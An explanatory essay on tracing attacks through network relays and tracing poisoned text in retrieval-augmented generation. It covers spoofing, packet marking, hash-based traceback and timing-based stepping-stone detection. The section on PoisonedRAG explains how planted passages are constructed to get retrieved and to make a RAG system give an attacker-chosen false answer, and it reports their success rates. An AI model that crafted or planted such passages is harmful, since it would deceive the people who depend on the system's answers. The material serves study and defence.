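# Tracing the origin of network attacks through relays, and of poisoned text in retrieval-augmented generation

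## What does it mean to find the origin of an attack or a text?

In computer security, attribution means establishing where an attack came from and who is behind it. Attackers make this hard in two main ways. Some put a false return address on the data they send. Others break into other people's machines and attack from there, so the traces at the victim lead to a stranger. A similar problem has since arisen with text. Many AI systems now answer questions by searching a store of documents, and anyone who gets a false document into that store can change the answers. The false claim may have passed through several websites before it got there. In both settings, the question "where did this come from?" can have several correct answers that are not interchangeable.

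### Packets, addresses and logins

Data crosses the Internet in packets, small blocks that travel separately. *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981) specifies that each packet begins with a header, which has one 32-bit field for the source address (that of the sending machine) and another for the destination address. Routers, the computers that join networks, read the destination address and pass the packet from one to the next until it arrives. The protocol treats each packet as unrelated to the others and does not require routers to record what they forward.

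Delivery of a packet does not depend on its source address. Clark and Landau (2011), in *Untangling Attribution*, compare a packet to a postcard, with the source address as the return address. The sender fills it in, and the postcard arrives whether or not the address is true. Robert Morris described this weakness in 1985, writing that "the source host itself fills in the IP source host id" (quoted in Savage, Wetherall and colleagues, 2001, *Network Support for IP Traceback*). Writing a false source address into a packet is called spoofing. Clark and Landau cite a 2009 experiment which concluded that nearly a third of Internet customers could spoof addresses without detection.

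A false address can itself cause harm. Ferguson and Senie (2000), in *Network Ingress Filtering*, describe an attacker who uses the address of an uninvolved organisation. The victim's administrator may then block all traffic from that organisation, shutting out its legitimate users and unknowingly helping the attacker.

Spoofing only works for attacks that don't need replies, because replies go to whatever source address the packet carries. An attacker can flood a server with traffic using a false address, but needs a working one to log in, look around and copy files. Clark and Landau observed that the source address was genuine in many attacks of their day.

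Attackers who need two-way traffic therefore hide by logging into one machine, from there into a second, and so on until they reach the victim. Zhang and Paxson, in *Detecting Stepping Stones*, call the sequence of logins a connection chain and each intermediate machine a stepping stone. Each login opens a new connection with its own packets, so the packets that reach the victim carry the correct source address of the last stepping stone, but their headers contain no information about the machines before it. Intruders often collect accounts on machines they have broken into and log in through a series of them before attacking. The chain is difficult to follow back in large part because different people run those machines.

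A relayed login is not suspicious in itself. When Zhang and Paxson tested their detector on traffic at large sites, they found many users who routinely logged in through intermediate machines for legitimate reasons.

Laundering an attack means passing it through an intermediary so that the evidence points to the intermediary. Zhang and Paxson, like Savage and colleagues, borrow the term from financial crime. Savage and colleagues distinguish a direct form, which uses stepping stones, from an indirect one, in which the attacker sends an ordinary server a request that bears the victim's address and the server, working as designed, replies to the victim. The term also fits text that reaches a reader through a site that copied it. The intermediary need not be complicit. The owner of a hacked computer is usually another victim, and a person who repeats a false claim on a forum may well believe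 it.

### How a RAG system gets its text

A language model's built-in knowledge stops when its training ends. It lacks yesterday's news and a client's private files, and it may invent an answer when it does not know something. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses this by fetching relevant text and giving it to the model along with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge it did not acquire in training.

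The work falls into two phases. The first, ingestion, happens before anyone asks a question. A crawler or other loader collects documents, such as web pages or office files, and extracts their text. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), loaders also preserve details such as the page's web address and a timestamp, which the system can store with the text. Software then splits each document into passages, often called chunks, typically of no more than 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The simplest method cuts at a fixed length, with some overlap, and can break off in the middle of a thought. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The system stores the passages and vectors in a database. The stored texts are called the corpus.

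The second phase begins with a user's question. As Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, explain, the same embedding model converts the question into a vector, and the system picks out the passages whose vectors lie closest to it. For a question Q and a stored text T, the score is

S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T)),

where f and g are the encoders for questions and texts (often a single model does both jobs) and Sim is a measure of similarity such as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The K passages with the highest scores, commonly the top five or so, go to the language model together with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. In newer "agentic" systems the model decides for itself whether to search, what to search for and how often, but Tang and colleagues find the same stages underneath.

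The people who run such a system control the retriever and choose the model, but they often have much less control over what enters the corpus. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) lists public web pages, content written to rank well in search engines, third-party crawlers and user uploads among the sources a deployer may not fully control. Planting text in a corpus to change a system's answers is called corpus poisoning.

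### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

Later researchers most often compare their own attacks with the one in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a USENIX Security 2025 paper. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer to it, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". The attacker can add a few texts to the corpus, for example by editing Wikipedia or posting fake news where a crawler will collect it, but cannot read the corpus or query the language model. In the harder version of the test, the attacker has no access to the retriever either.

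A planted passage then has to meet two conditions. It must score high enough to be among the top K for the chosen question (the retrieval condition), and once retrieved, it must lead the model to give the chosen answer (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict. A passage that merely repeats the question is similar enough to be retrieved, but it asserts nothing that would lead the model to the chosen answer.

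Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage from two parts, P = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means that one text follows the other. They have GPT-4 write I, about 30 words that support the wrong answer, then check that a model gives that answer when it sees only those words, and try again if it does not. Two or three attempts are usually enough. An attacker without access to the retriever uses the question itself as S, because no other text is more similar to it.

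They tested this on three public collections of questions, each with its own corpus. Two corpora came from Wikipedia, with about 2.7 million and 5.2 million texts, and one came from the wider web, with 8.8 million. For each collection they chose 100 questions with short factual answers and planted five passages per question. The attacker had no access to the retriever, yet across eight language models the systems gave the attacker's answer to between 88% and 99% of the questions. An attack counted as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the output. This is a loose test, but the researchers got similar figures when they read the answers themselves (92% instead of 97% for GPT-4 on the smallest corpus).

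Their comparisons also show that both conditions matter. On the smallest corpus, passages containing only the question were always retrieved but succeeded 3% of the time. Passages containing only the false statement made up about half of the retrieved passages and succeeded 69% of the time.

The headline figure comes from a test in which the system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so on the smallest corpus 96% of what the model saw was the attacker's text. A real attacker may not manage to plant so much. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five attacks, including a one-passage version of PoisonedRAG, on eight language models, and limited each attack to a single passage of at most 100 words. Success depended heavily on the model, and no attack was consistently the strongest. A passage that merely asserts the wrong answer, as PoisonedRAG's does, may work on cheaper models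 but less well on frontier ones, which may be more likely to check a retrieved claim against what they learned in training. Zhurekbay and colleagues still conclude that a single planted document is a persistent threat.

### Four questions in one word

Two invented cases help to separate the things that "origin" can mean.

An attacker at a laptop logs into a hacked university server, from there into a hacked computer at a dental practice, and from there into a company's file server, where the attacker deletes the payroll records.

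In the other case, someone falsely claims on a web page that a pump manufacturer is bankrupt. A forum user repeats the claim, and a news aggregator copies the forum post. A crawler then adds the aggregator's page to the corpus of a RAG system that investors use. An investor who asks the system about the manufacturer gets the answer that it is bankrupt.

| Question | Relayed login | Copied claim |
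|---|---|---|
| Which item did the harm? | The login session that deleted the records | The passage in the corpus about the bankruptcy |
| What was its immediate source? | The dental practice's computer | The news aggregator |
| Where did it start? | The attacker's laptop | The planted page |
| Who is responsible? | The attacker, or whoever gave the orders | The page's author, or whoever paid for it |

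Clark and Landau argue that "the attribution problem" is really several problems, and the table shows why it is useful to separate them. Suppose the company's staff have found the session that deleted the records. They know what happened, but they know that the connection came from the dental practice's address only if their server logged it. The RAG operator has a similar problem with the passage about the pump manufacturer. The passage may not mention the aggregator, so the operator depends on whether the loader kept the web address.

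Suppose next that investigators have correctly identified the dental practice's computer as the immediate source of the commands, and the aggregator as the immediate source of the claim. They still haven't found the laptop or the planted page. Clark and Landau describe an attacker who goes from computer A through B and C to reach D, and they remark that it does little good to ask who owns B and C, which the attacker "just penetrated in passing". To trace the attack from D back to A, an investigator needs information from machines that belong to other people, and the trail may end before it reaches A.

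Finding where an attack started does not identify a culprit. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin distinguishes three answers to "who is responsible?": the machine, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately to blame. In his example, a US Defense Department computer is attacked from a computer in Arkansas whose owner, Karen, has done nothing. George launched the attack from a computer in Greece. Technical evidence might lead investigators to the Greek computer, but as far as they could tell, anyone could have been using it, perhaps with George's stolen password.

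Proving that it was George would not settle the matter either. He is a Chinese citizen and belongs to a Russian criminal group whose leader is friends with an officer in Russia's security service. The officer had recently complained to the leader over dinner about activity at the San Francisco site. Lin thinks one could plausibly blame Greece, China, the criminal group or the Russian state, and that choosing among them takes legal and political judgement as well as facts. A planted web page raises a similar problem, because the person named on the domain registration, the writer of the text and the client who ordered it may be three different parties.

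The answer worth finding depends on what the investigator wants to do with it. Clark and Landau note that to stop a flood of traffic, a victim needs the addresses of enough attacking machines to reduce the load, and needs them immediately. To prosecute the person who controls those machines, the authorities need a name, but they have more time to find it. A RAG operator who only wants to correct one answer can delete the harmful passage. But if the aggregator's page is still up, the next crawl may bring the claim back, and if the operator blocks the aggregator, the same claim can arrive through another site that copied it.

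Researchers do not use the vocabulary consistently, so it is easy to mistake one kind of answer for another. Savage and colleagues use "traceback" to mean identifying the machines that directly generate attack traffic and the path the traffic takes, and they point out that this finds the source of the traffic, not necessarily the attacker. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same word to mean finding the poisoned passages in the corpus. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses "responsibility attribution" and also refers to tracing origins, but it too assigns responsibility to a text in the database. In the pump manufacturer's case, either method would, if it worked, return the passage that the crawler took from the aggregator, but the forum, the planted page and its author would remain unknown.

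## How can packets with false source addresses be traced?

A sender can put a false source address on a packet, but an attacker normally cannot log in using one. Logins run over TCP, a protocol in which two machines set up a connection before exchanging data. The caller sends an opening packet, the server replies with a number, and the caller must return a matching acknowledgement. If the opening packet has a false source address, the server sends the number to that address, so the attacker does not see it and normally cannot complete the connection.

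*An Analysis of Using Reflectors for Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (Paxson, 2001) describes an exception. Some systems of the time used predictable numbers, so an attacker could guess the next one and continue the exchange without seeing the server's replies. Because the replies stayed hidden, the attacker could not use guessing to read someone's files. To learn the pattern, the attacker generally had to open several genuine connections first, which could leave a real address in the server's logs.

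In a flooding attack, the attacker tries to exhaust the victim's network link or computing capacity by sending a large volume of packets. The attacker does not need replies, so can write a different random source address into every packet. These addresses do not reveal where the packets came from, but each packet still reached the victim through a particular series of routers. Traceback means trying to recover that series.

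### Asking one router at a time

Savage and colleagues describe how network operators traced floods around 2000. The victim identified a feature that the attack packets shared and described it to its Internet provider, usually by telephone. An operator there set a filter on the router nearest the victim to find the link on which matching packets arrived. That link led to the next router upstream, where the operator repeated the test. At the edge of the provider's network, another provider had to take over. Its staff might be unavailable or lack the skills, and many providers had no financial reason to help. The attack also had to last until the trace was complete.

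Burch and Cheswick's method traces attack traffic without help from network operators. The victim induces machines elsewhere on the Internet to send bursts of traffic over each upstream link in turn. If the attack traffic drops during a burst, it probably comes over that link. Savage and colleagues thought the method ingenious but unsuitable for routine use, since it is itself a denial-of-service attack.

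### Random marks

Savage and colleagues wanted victims to be able to trace a flood without outside help, even after it had ended. They proposed that routers write path information into the packets they forward. The simplest way to do this would be to list every router in each packet, but packets would grow along the way, and an attacker could fill any space reserved for the list with false entries.

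They also considered a single slot, into which each router writes its address with some fixed probability, replacing whatever is there. The victim sees the addresses of nearby routers more often, because fewer routers come after them to overwrite the slot, so it can work out the routers' order from the counts. But on a path of 15 routers with a marking probability of 0.51, the victim needs more than 42,000 packets on average before the farthest router's address appears.

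Their solution, edge sampling, records links between neighbouring routers instead of single routers. Each packet has three extra fields: start, end and distance. A router handles a packet in one of two ways:

- With probability p, it marks the packet. It writes its own address into the start field and sets the distance to 0.
- Otherwise, it leaves the start field alone. If the distance is 0, the previous router has just marked the packet, so this router writes its own address into the end field. Whether or not it does so, it adds 1 to the distance.

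Suppose a packet passes through routers A, B and C, in that order, and only A marks it.

| After router | Start | End | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | empty | 0 |
| B | A | B | 1 |
| C | A | B | 2 |

The victim learns from this packet that A is linked to B and that two routers have handled the packet since A marked it. Another packet, marked by B but not by C, shows the link from B to C, at distance 1. A packet marked by C arrives with distance 0, so C is next to the victim. The victim can combine the three packets to reconstruct the whole path.

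How many packets does the victim need? Take a path of d routers. The farthest router's mark survives only if that router marks the packet and the other d − 1 do not, which has probability p(1 − p)^(d−1). Marks from nearer routers are more common. To get an upper bound, Savage and colleagues assume that every router's mark is as rare as the farthest one's. The task then resembles collecting a full set of d equally common picture cards, which takes about d ln(d) cards on average. A packet brings some router's mark with probability at least d × p(1 − p)^(d−1), so the two factors of d cancel and the expected number of packets X satisfies

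E(X) < ln(d) / (p(1 − p)^(d−1)).

For p = 1/25 and d = 10, about one packet in 36 carries the farthest router's mark, and the bound is about 83 packets. Savage and colleagues give 108 because their calculations include a small constant that the printed formula omits, although adding it gives about 104. The bound is lowest when p = 1/d, but a router cannot determine in advance how long a packet's path will be. Savage and colleagues chose 1/25 because few Internet paths have more than 25 steps.

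The figure of 83 is for packets with room for all three fields, which take up 72 bits. An ordinary packet header doesn't have that much space. Savage and colleagues proposed reusing a 16-bit field that receivers need only when a router has split a packet into pieces, which happened to fewer than 0.25% of packets. To fit a link into this field, they combine the addresses of the link's two routers into one 32-bit number, add 32 bits for error checking, and split the result into eight fragments. Each marked packet carries one 8-bit fragment, three bits for its position and five bits for the distance.

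With k fragments per link, the bound becomes k ln(kd) / (p(1 − p)^(d−1)). For eight fragments and the same path, the bound is just under 1,300 packets, and 2,150 packets are enough for 95% certainty. In simulations with 1,000 runs for each path length, the victim could reconstruct most paths with 1,000 to 2,000 packets, which many floods deliver within seconds.

### Forged marks

*On the Effectiveness of Probabilistic Packet Marking for IP Traceback*, by Park and Lee, examines how an attacker can exploit packets that no router marks. A packet passes all d routers unmarked with probability (1 − p)^d, and the attacker may have written the start and end addresses it arrives with. In this example, p = 1/25 and d = 10, so about 66% of packets reach the victim unmarked. Fewer than 3% carry the farthest router's mark, so potential forgeries outnumber those marks by 24 to 1.

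The distance field limits which links an attacker can forge. Every router that does not mark a packet adds 1 to the field, so a forged mark that passes A, B and C arrives with a distance of at least 3. The attacker therefore cannot invent a link between A and the victim, but can still invent routers beyond A, making the path seem to continue to some other network.

A higher marking probability leaves fewer packets for the attacker to forge, but fewer marks from distant routers survive, because routers nearer the victim overwrite them more often. Park and Lee analysed this as a contest in which the defender chooses the marking probability and the attacker chooses the volume of traffic and the false marks. For paths of up to 25 steps and attacks of several thousand packets, they found that a victim could narrow a single source down to between two and five equally likely sites. They therefore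 considered marking effective against one attacking machine. If the attacker spreads the same volume over many machines, each sends fewer packets and the uncertainty grows.

The fragments are also harder to reassemble when many machines attack, because the victim cannot tell which ones belong together. Savage and colleagues estimated that a victim might have to try roughly a billion combinations if ten attackers used entirely separate paths. Song and Perrig reduced this problem by assuming that the victim has a map of the network, which lets each mark carry less information.

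They also developed a defence against forgery that Savage and colleagues had outlined. Each router adds a short authentication code to its marks, using a secret that changes often. The victim later obtains the secrets from the networks concerned and discards any mark with the wrong code. This would stop an attacker from extending the path at will, but it requires some of the contact between organisations that marking was supposed to make unnecessary.

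### Tracing a single packet

Marking cannot trace an attack that consists of one packet, and in 2001 a single well-aimed packet could disable several widely used operating systems and routers. *Hash-Based IP Traceback* (Snoeren, Partridge and colleagues, 2001) presents a system for such cases, in which each router keeps a record of what it forwarded and leaves the packets unchanged.

Snoeren and colleagues ruled out storing complete packets because, by their calculation, a router with 16 links of 10 gigabits per second would need 1.2 terabytes of fast storage for one minute of traffic. An intruder who broke into the router could also read everything stored there. They instead store a fingerprint of each packet, computed from 28 bytes: the parts of the header that routers do not normally change, and the first eight bytes of the contents. In a sample of nearly a million packets from a university's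 Internet gateway, only 0.00092% had the same 28 bytes as a different packet.

The fingerprints go into a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each packet, the router applies k hash functions, formulas that turn the 28 bytes into seemingly random positions in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To find out later whether a packet came through, one computes its positions again. If any of the bits is still 0, the router did not forward the packet. If all of them are 1, it probably did, but other packets may have set the same bits by chance. When a filter of m bits holds n packets, the false positive rate is approximately

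P = (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

With three hash functions and five bits per packet, P is 9.2%. Eight functions and twelve bits per packet reduce it to about 0.3%.

A trace starts with a copy of the packet, its approximate time of arrival and the last router before the victim. The system collects the filters for that time from the routers in the area and works backwards, checking the neighbours of the last router, then the neighbours of every router whose filter matches the packet, until no more match. Each router uses its own hash functions, so a false match at one router does not make a false match at the next more likely. If the neighbours of each router on the true path produce an average of one-eighth of a false match, the trace of a 32-router path will include fewer than five wrong routers. Simulations based on the network of a national provider produced fewer errors than this calculation predicts.

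The filters use five bits per packet, and an average packet is about 1,000 bits, so a router needs storage equal to 0.5% of the traffic it can carry. For the largest core router that Snoeren and colleagues considered, that was 23.4 gigabytes per minute. They assumed that routers would keep the filters for about a minute, so someone has to recognise the attack packet and request a trace within that time. The search can run later, once the system has copied the relevant filters elsewhere.

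In 2003, one of the developers of hash-based traceback replied on NANOG, a mailing list for North American network operators, to a contributor who liked the idea but saw two practical limitations (*quick note on hash based tracebacks*). Tracing had to happen more or less in real time, and routers would need very large amounts of very fast memory. The memory must be fast because a router has to record packets as they arrive. Snoeren and colleagues calculated that ordinary memory chips of the time would be too slow above about 20 million packets per second.

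### When innocent servers send the flood

Both methods lead to the machine that sent the packets, which in a reflector attack belongs to an uninvolved third party. This attack is the indirect form of laundering. The attacker uses hijacked computers to send requests bearing the victim's address to ordinary servers, called reflectors, which then send their replies to the victim. Paxson thought an attacker could use as many as a million reflectors.

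The victim sees only genuine source addresses, so it can identify the reflectors without traceback. It still does not know who sent the requests. The operator of a reflector has received some of those requests, but they carry the victim's address as their source.

The operator could in principle trace the requests back, but Paxson showed that reflectors make this very slow if the method depends on receiving many packets. Suppose 1,000 hijacked computers each send 1,000 requests per second, spread evenly over a million reflectors. The victim receives a million replies per second, but each reflector gets only one request per second, and one from any particular hijacked computer about every 17 minutes. The reflector's operator would have to wait about 15 days to collect the 1,300 packets from one computer that the marking example requires.

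Hash-based tracing does not have this weakness, because it can start from a single packet. Paxson observed that an attacker facing hash-based tracing would do better to confine each hijacked computer to a few reflectors, so that one alert operator could not expose many hijacked computers.

Barros proposed a different solution, based on an earlier scheme by Bellovin in which a router occasionally picks a packet and sends a separate message about it to the packet's destination. Barros suggested sending some of these messages to the source address instead. In a reflector attack that address is the victim's, so the victim receives this evidence however many reflectors the attacker uses.

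Attackers often choose reflectors whose replies are much larger than the requests, which multiplies the volume of the flood. *Grey Rhino Warning* (2025) examines these amplification attacks on networks that use IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol. Researchers can study the sources of amplification attacks by running a honeypot, a decoy server that looks like a useful reflector. When attackers include the honeypot in an attack, it receives their forged requests directly. The requests do not contain the sender's real address, but researchers can change the route by which they arrive.

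*Martians Among Us* (2025) lists one such technique, BGP poisoning combined with passive honeypots, among the more intrusive ways to find networks that let packets with false source addresses through. Networks use the BGP protocol to announce which addresses they can reach, and each announced route lists the networks along it. A network normally rejects a route that already includes it, to prevent loops. Researchers can therefore add a suspected network to the route that leads to their honeypot. If the forged requests then stop, they were probably coming from that network or passing through it. The attack has to last long enough for such tests, which can identify a network but not a particular machine.

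### Why routers do not keep the evidence

Neither marking nor hash-based logging became a normal function of Internet routers, partly because both have technical drawbacks. *Large-Scale IP Traceback in High-Speed Internet* reports that marking needs either an extremely large number of packets or an infeasible amount of computation unless the attacker is close to the victim, and that logging needs large and expensive memory. Marking also interferes with other uses of the header. Savage and colleagues acknowledged that their scheme was incompatible with part of IPsec, a set of security protocols, because IPsec protects the field they wanted to change. IPv6 headers do not have that field.

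Researchers disagreed about whether providers could introduce such systems gradually. Savage and colleagues designed edge sampling to tolerate routers that do not take part, which are simply missing from the reconstructed path. In *FIT*, Perrig, Yaar and Song (2005) nevertheless criticized existing proposals for not supporting gradual deployment, needing thousands of packets for each path, and performing poorly against large distributed attacks.

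Even a technically sound tracing system would need providers to cooperate. Snoeren and colleagues expected many providers to run their own systems, because providers might lack the technical or political basis for a shared one. A trace could then continue past one provider's network only if the next provider accepted its queries. A provider that installed the equipment would pay for it, while much of the benefit would go to victims on other networks.

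### Stopping false addresses at the source

A false address is much easier to detect near the sender than near the victim. A provider knows which addresses it has assigned to a customer, so its router can discard any packet from that customer with a different source address. Ferguson and Senie recommended this filtering. A router in the middle of the Internet cannot determine which addresses are legitimate, because its links carry traffic from many networks.

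Filtering does not make the source address fully reliable because, as Savage and colleagues note, an attacker could still use the address of any of the hundreds or thousands of other machines on the same network. But the victim would at least know which network to contact. If every network filtered its outgoing traffic, attackers could also no longer reach reflectors on other networks with requests that carry the victim's address.

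Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Source Address Validation Deployment Status*, a working document for an Internet standards body, that there is no comprehensive knowledge of how many networks filter out packets with false source addresses. Only 1.6% of the networks visible in Internet routing belong to MANRS, an industry initiative that recommends this filtering, and not all members follow the recommendation.

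Testing a network's outgoing traffic is difficult because a packet with a false address has to be sent from inside the network. The best-known project, CAIDA Spoofer, relies on volunteers who install a program that sends such packets to the project's servers. In 2024 it tested more than 2,000 of the tens of thousands of networks that make up the Internet. Only about half of those tests used a public address. In the others, the volunteer's computer was behind a device that rewrites addresses, such as a home router, and that device may have blocked the packets even if the network itself does no filtering.

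Researchers can also test some networks from outside. They send a query meant for the DNS, the Internet's name directory, to an address in the network. A misconfigured device there may forward the query to a DNS server elsewhere without replacing the researchers' source address with its own. The query then leaves the network with a source address from outside it, and if the DNS server answers the researchers directly, the network evidently did not filter the query. If no answer comes, the network may have blocked the query, or it may have no such device. Wang and colleagues therefore point out that the test can identify networks that fail to filter but cannot confirm that a network does filter.

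Other evidence suggests that filtering is far from universal. *Martians Among Us* looked for packets whose source addresses are reserved for private or other special uses and should never appear on the public Internet. Over 84 sets of measurements, the number of networks that passed on such packets trended clearly upward. An older study it cites found that 72% of the members of a large European exchange point, where networks connect to one another, sent packets with similar invalid addresses. These figures don't measure spoofing directly, because a network might pass on reserved addresses through some other configuration error and still block a customer who uses someone else's public address.

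Filtering by the sender's network, like every method of packet traceback, is also of limited use for identifying an attacker. According to *A Little Background On Trace Back* (2003), course material on network security, these methods can lead only to the host that sent the false packets, which an attacker will typically have reached through several stepping stones.

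## Why does packet tracing stop at a relay, and how are connections matched across it?

If every router on the Internet kept a perfect record of the packets it forwarded, investigators of the payroll deletion could trace the attacker's commands from the company's server back to the dental practice's computer. That computer sent the commands under its own address, but the attacker's instructions to it arrived in other packets on another connection, and nothing in the routers' records links the two connections.

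The incoming and outgoing connections are linked only inside the dental practice's computer. Its network software takes the data out of the incoming packets and passes it to the program in which the attacker is typing. A second program then sends the attacker's commands to the company in new packets, which do not carry the old packets' path marks and have different fingerprints. *A Little Background On Trace Back* therefore places the problem beyond the network layer, the level at which routers work.

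Clark and Landau (2010), in *The problem isn't attribution*, examined calls for linking each Internet packet to a person and concluded that this would have limited forensic value. In an attack that passes through several machines, the packets that reach the victim would identify only someone connected with the last relay.

Savage and colleagues suggested carrying a packet trace past an intermediary by having it copy the path marks. A DNS server, for example, could copy the marks from each request into its reply, so the victim of a reflector attack could trace the path back to the sender of the request. However, the combined path might be too long for the distance field. Stepping stones pose a more basic problem, because the attacker controls the machine that would have to copy the marks.

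### Relying on the machines in the chain

Some early systems relied on the machines themselves to track logins. In the Distributed Intrusion Detection System (DIDS), each machine sent summaries of its activity records to a central computer, which followed users from one login to the next. This could work inside one organisation, but *A Little Background On Trace Back* calls it infeasible for the whole Internet.

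The Caller Identification System had no central computer. When a user on one machine tried to log into another, the second machine requested the chain of logins so far from the first. It then requested the same information from every earlier machine and admitted the user only if all the responses agreed. These checks added considerable overhead to ordinary logins.

Both systems depend on accurate information from machines that the attacker may control. An attacker with full control of a stepping stone can delete or forge its login records, as Wang points out in *The Loop Fallacy and Serialization in Tracing Intrusion Connections through Stepping Stones* (2004). False information from a single machine can misdirect the whole trace.

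The US Air Force used a more aggressive method called Caller ID. Its staff broke into the stepping stones in reverse order, using the same kinds of attack as the intruder. The method had legal complications, and the intruder could easily notice the staff's activity. It could also fail if the intruder had fixed the weakness after breaking in.

Other researchers looked for evidence outside the machines. A monitor on a network link can record the traffic that enters and leaves a stepping stone, and it does not have to rely on the machine itself. The difficulty is finding a property of the traffic that stays the same or nearly the same from one connection to the next.

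### Comparing what the connections contain

The most obvious way to match connections is by the text they carry. If an attacker types "ls", the command that lists files on a Unix machine, those two letters cross every connection in the chain, and so does the list of files that comes back. In *Holding Intruders Accountable on the Internet* (1995), Staniford-Chen and Heberlein proposed that monitors at different points store a small summary of each connection's contents, called a thumbprint. Investigators could later compare thumbprints to see which connections had carried the same session.

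Zhang and Paxson report that this approach proved effective, although the contents of two connections in a chain never match perfectly. The thumbprints summarise successive intervals, using features such as how often each character occurs. Text typed at the end of one interval may not reach the next connection until the following interval. An attacker may also use one stepping stone to attack two victims at once, so the incoming connection mixes both sessions. Monitors in different places also need synchronised clocks to compare the same intervals.

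Zhang and Paxson also tried a test that needed much less computation. At login, many systems of the time showed users the date, time and origin of their last login. This line is usually unique, so if it appears on two connections, they probably belong to the same chain. In several hours of traffic from the University of California at Berkeley, the test found 20 genuine pairs and one false one. The test doesn't work on systems that don't display this line.

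A defender can also add something recognisable to the text. *Tracing Intruders behind Stepping Stones* presents Sleepy Watermark Tracing, which starts only after someone detects an intrusion. The attacked machine then inserts a watermark into its replies to the intruder, and routers along the path look for it. In a prototype, a single packet from the intruder was enough to trace the connection to the trustworthy gateway nearest its origin. Even an idle connection could be traced, but an intruder who knew about the system might be able to remove the watermark.

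Encryption defeats all these methods. SSH, the usual program for secure remote logins, encrypts each connection separately. A stepping stone decrypts what it receives and re-encrypts it with a different key, so the same command looks like unrelated data on the two sides. According to *Non-blind watermarking of network flows* (2012), only characteristics such as the sizes, number and timing of packets can then be compared. Even these change along the way, because software may pad packets or resend lost ones, and network delays vary.

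### Matching the pauses

Zhang and Paxson's method, published in 2000, matches connections using only timing. It relies on people typing unevenly. Earlier studies of Internet traffic had found that about a quarter of keystroke packets come at least half a second after the previous one, and 1.6% at least ten seconds after. When the attacker starts typing again after a pause, the first keystroke crosses the incoming connection and, moments later, the outgoing one. Two unrelated connections may also become active at the same moment, but they are unlikely to do so repeatedly.

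The method treats a connection as idle once it has carried no new data for more than 0.5 seconds. The next packet with new data ends the idle period. If idle periods on two connections end within 80 milliseconds of each other, this counts as a coincidence. For connections with n₁ and n₂ idle periods and c coincidences, the first test is

c / min(n₁, n₂) ≥ 0.3.

The method matches two connections only if at least 30% of the idle periods on the connection with fewer of them coincide with idle periods on the other. It compares when activity starts, not when it stops, because a slow connection takes longer to finish carrying the same data.

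To exclude accidental matches, Zhang and Paxson also required the coincidences to have a consistent order. Keystrokes should always appear first on the connection nearer the attacker, and output from the victim's machine should always appear first on the connection nearer the victim. The method therefore examines each direction of traffic separately.

There must also be several coincidences in a row. Zhang and Paxson added this rule after a false match between two sessions in which the same person was reading mail. The mail program sent a little data about once a second on each connection, but at slightly different rates, so the connections drifted in and out of step and produced many coincidences. The rule requires two consecutive coincidences if the monitor observes both the connection into a stepping stone and the connection out of it. Very long connections can produce consecutive coincidences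 by chance, so their number must also be at least 2% of the number of idle periods in whichever connection has fewer.

Suppose a monitor on the university's Internet link records the attacker's incoming login and two outgoing logins from the same server, one to the dental practice and one belonging to an unrelated user. These invented figures show when idle periods end, in seconds, in the traffic flowing in the same direction as the keystrokes.

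| Idle period | Attacker's incoming login | Login to the dental practice | Unrelated login |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.15 |
| 3 | 9.40 | 9.42 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 14.00 | 14.20 | 14.90 |
| 5 | 17.30 | 17.33 | 19.50 |

The login to the dental practice has four coincidences with the incoming one, a ratio of 4/5 = 0.8. The first three are consecutive, and the incoming connection always becomes active first. The fourth row doesn't count as a coincidence because its delay is 200 milliseconds, but the pair still passes every test. The unrelated login coincides with the incoming one only once, a ratio of 0.2, and the method rejects it.

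The attacker might also move from one university server to another before connecting to the dental practice. The monitor on the Internet link would not record the connection between the two servers. It would have to match a login into the first server with a login out of the second, and could not narrow the search to connections that share a machine. Zhang and Paxson call this an indirect stepping stone, and they require four consecutive coincidences and a share of 4% to identify one. They tested how much the number of consecutive coincidences matters by varying it on the Berkeley traffic while keeping the 80-millisecond window and the 0.3 ratio.

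| Consecutive coincidences required | False indirect pairs | Missed indirect pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,486 | 0 |
| 2 | 134 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 0 | 5 |

A weak test fails badly because there are so many possible pairs. The Berkeley recording contains 7,319 connections, which could form almost 27 million pairs. The program can quickly exclude most of these, such as pairs in which both connections enter the site or both leave it, and pairs in which the connection that started first also ended first. A login has to stay open while the attacker uses it to reach the next machine, so the connection nearer the attacker should normally start first and end last.

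### How well the timing method worked

To measure accuracy, Zhang and Paxson needed traffic in which they could identify the true pairs by other means. They used recordings of Telnet and Rlogin, two older login programs that do not encrypt their traffic. A separate program searched the output of all the sessions for lines that appeared exactly twice and listed pairs of connections that shared several such lines. The researchers then read the listed sessions to check the pairs.

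The first recording covered one day at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The text comparison identified 23 pairs among 3,831 connections. The timing method found 21 of them, with no false pairs. The two it missed lasted 15 and 34 seconds, which left few pauses to compare.

The second was the Berkeley recording, which covered five and a half hours. The text comparison found 47 pairs, and the timing method found 74, including all but five of those 47. The researchers inspected the 32 pairs that only the timing method had found and concluded that they were genuine. The text comparison had missed some of them because a chat program's cursor movements confused it, and another because one of the transcripts included data that the network had sent twice.

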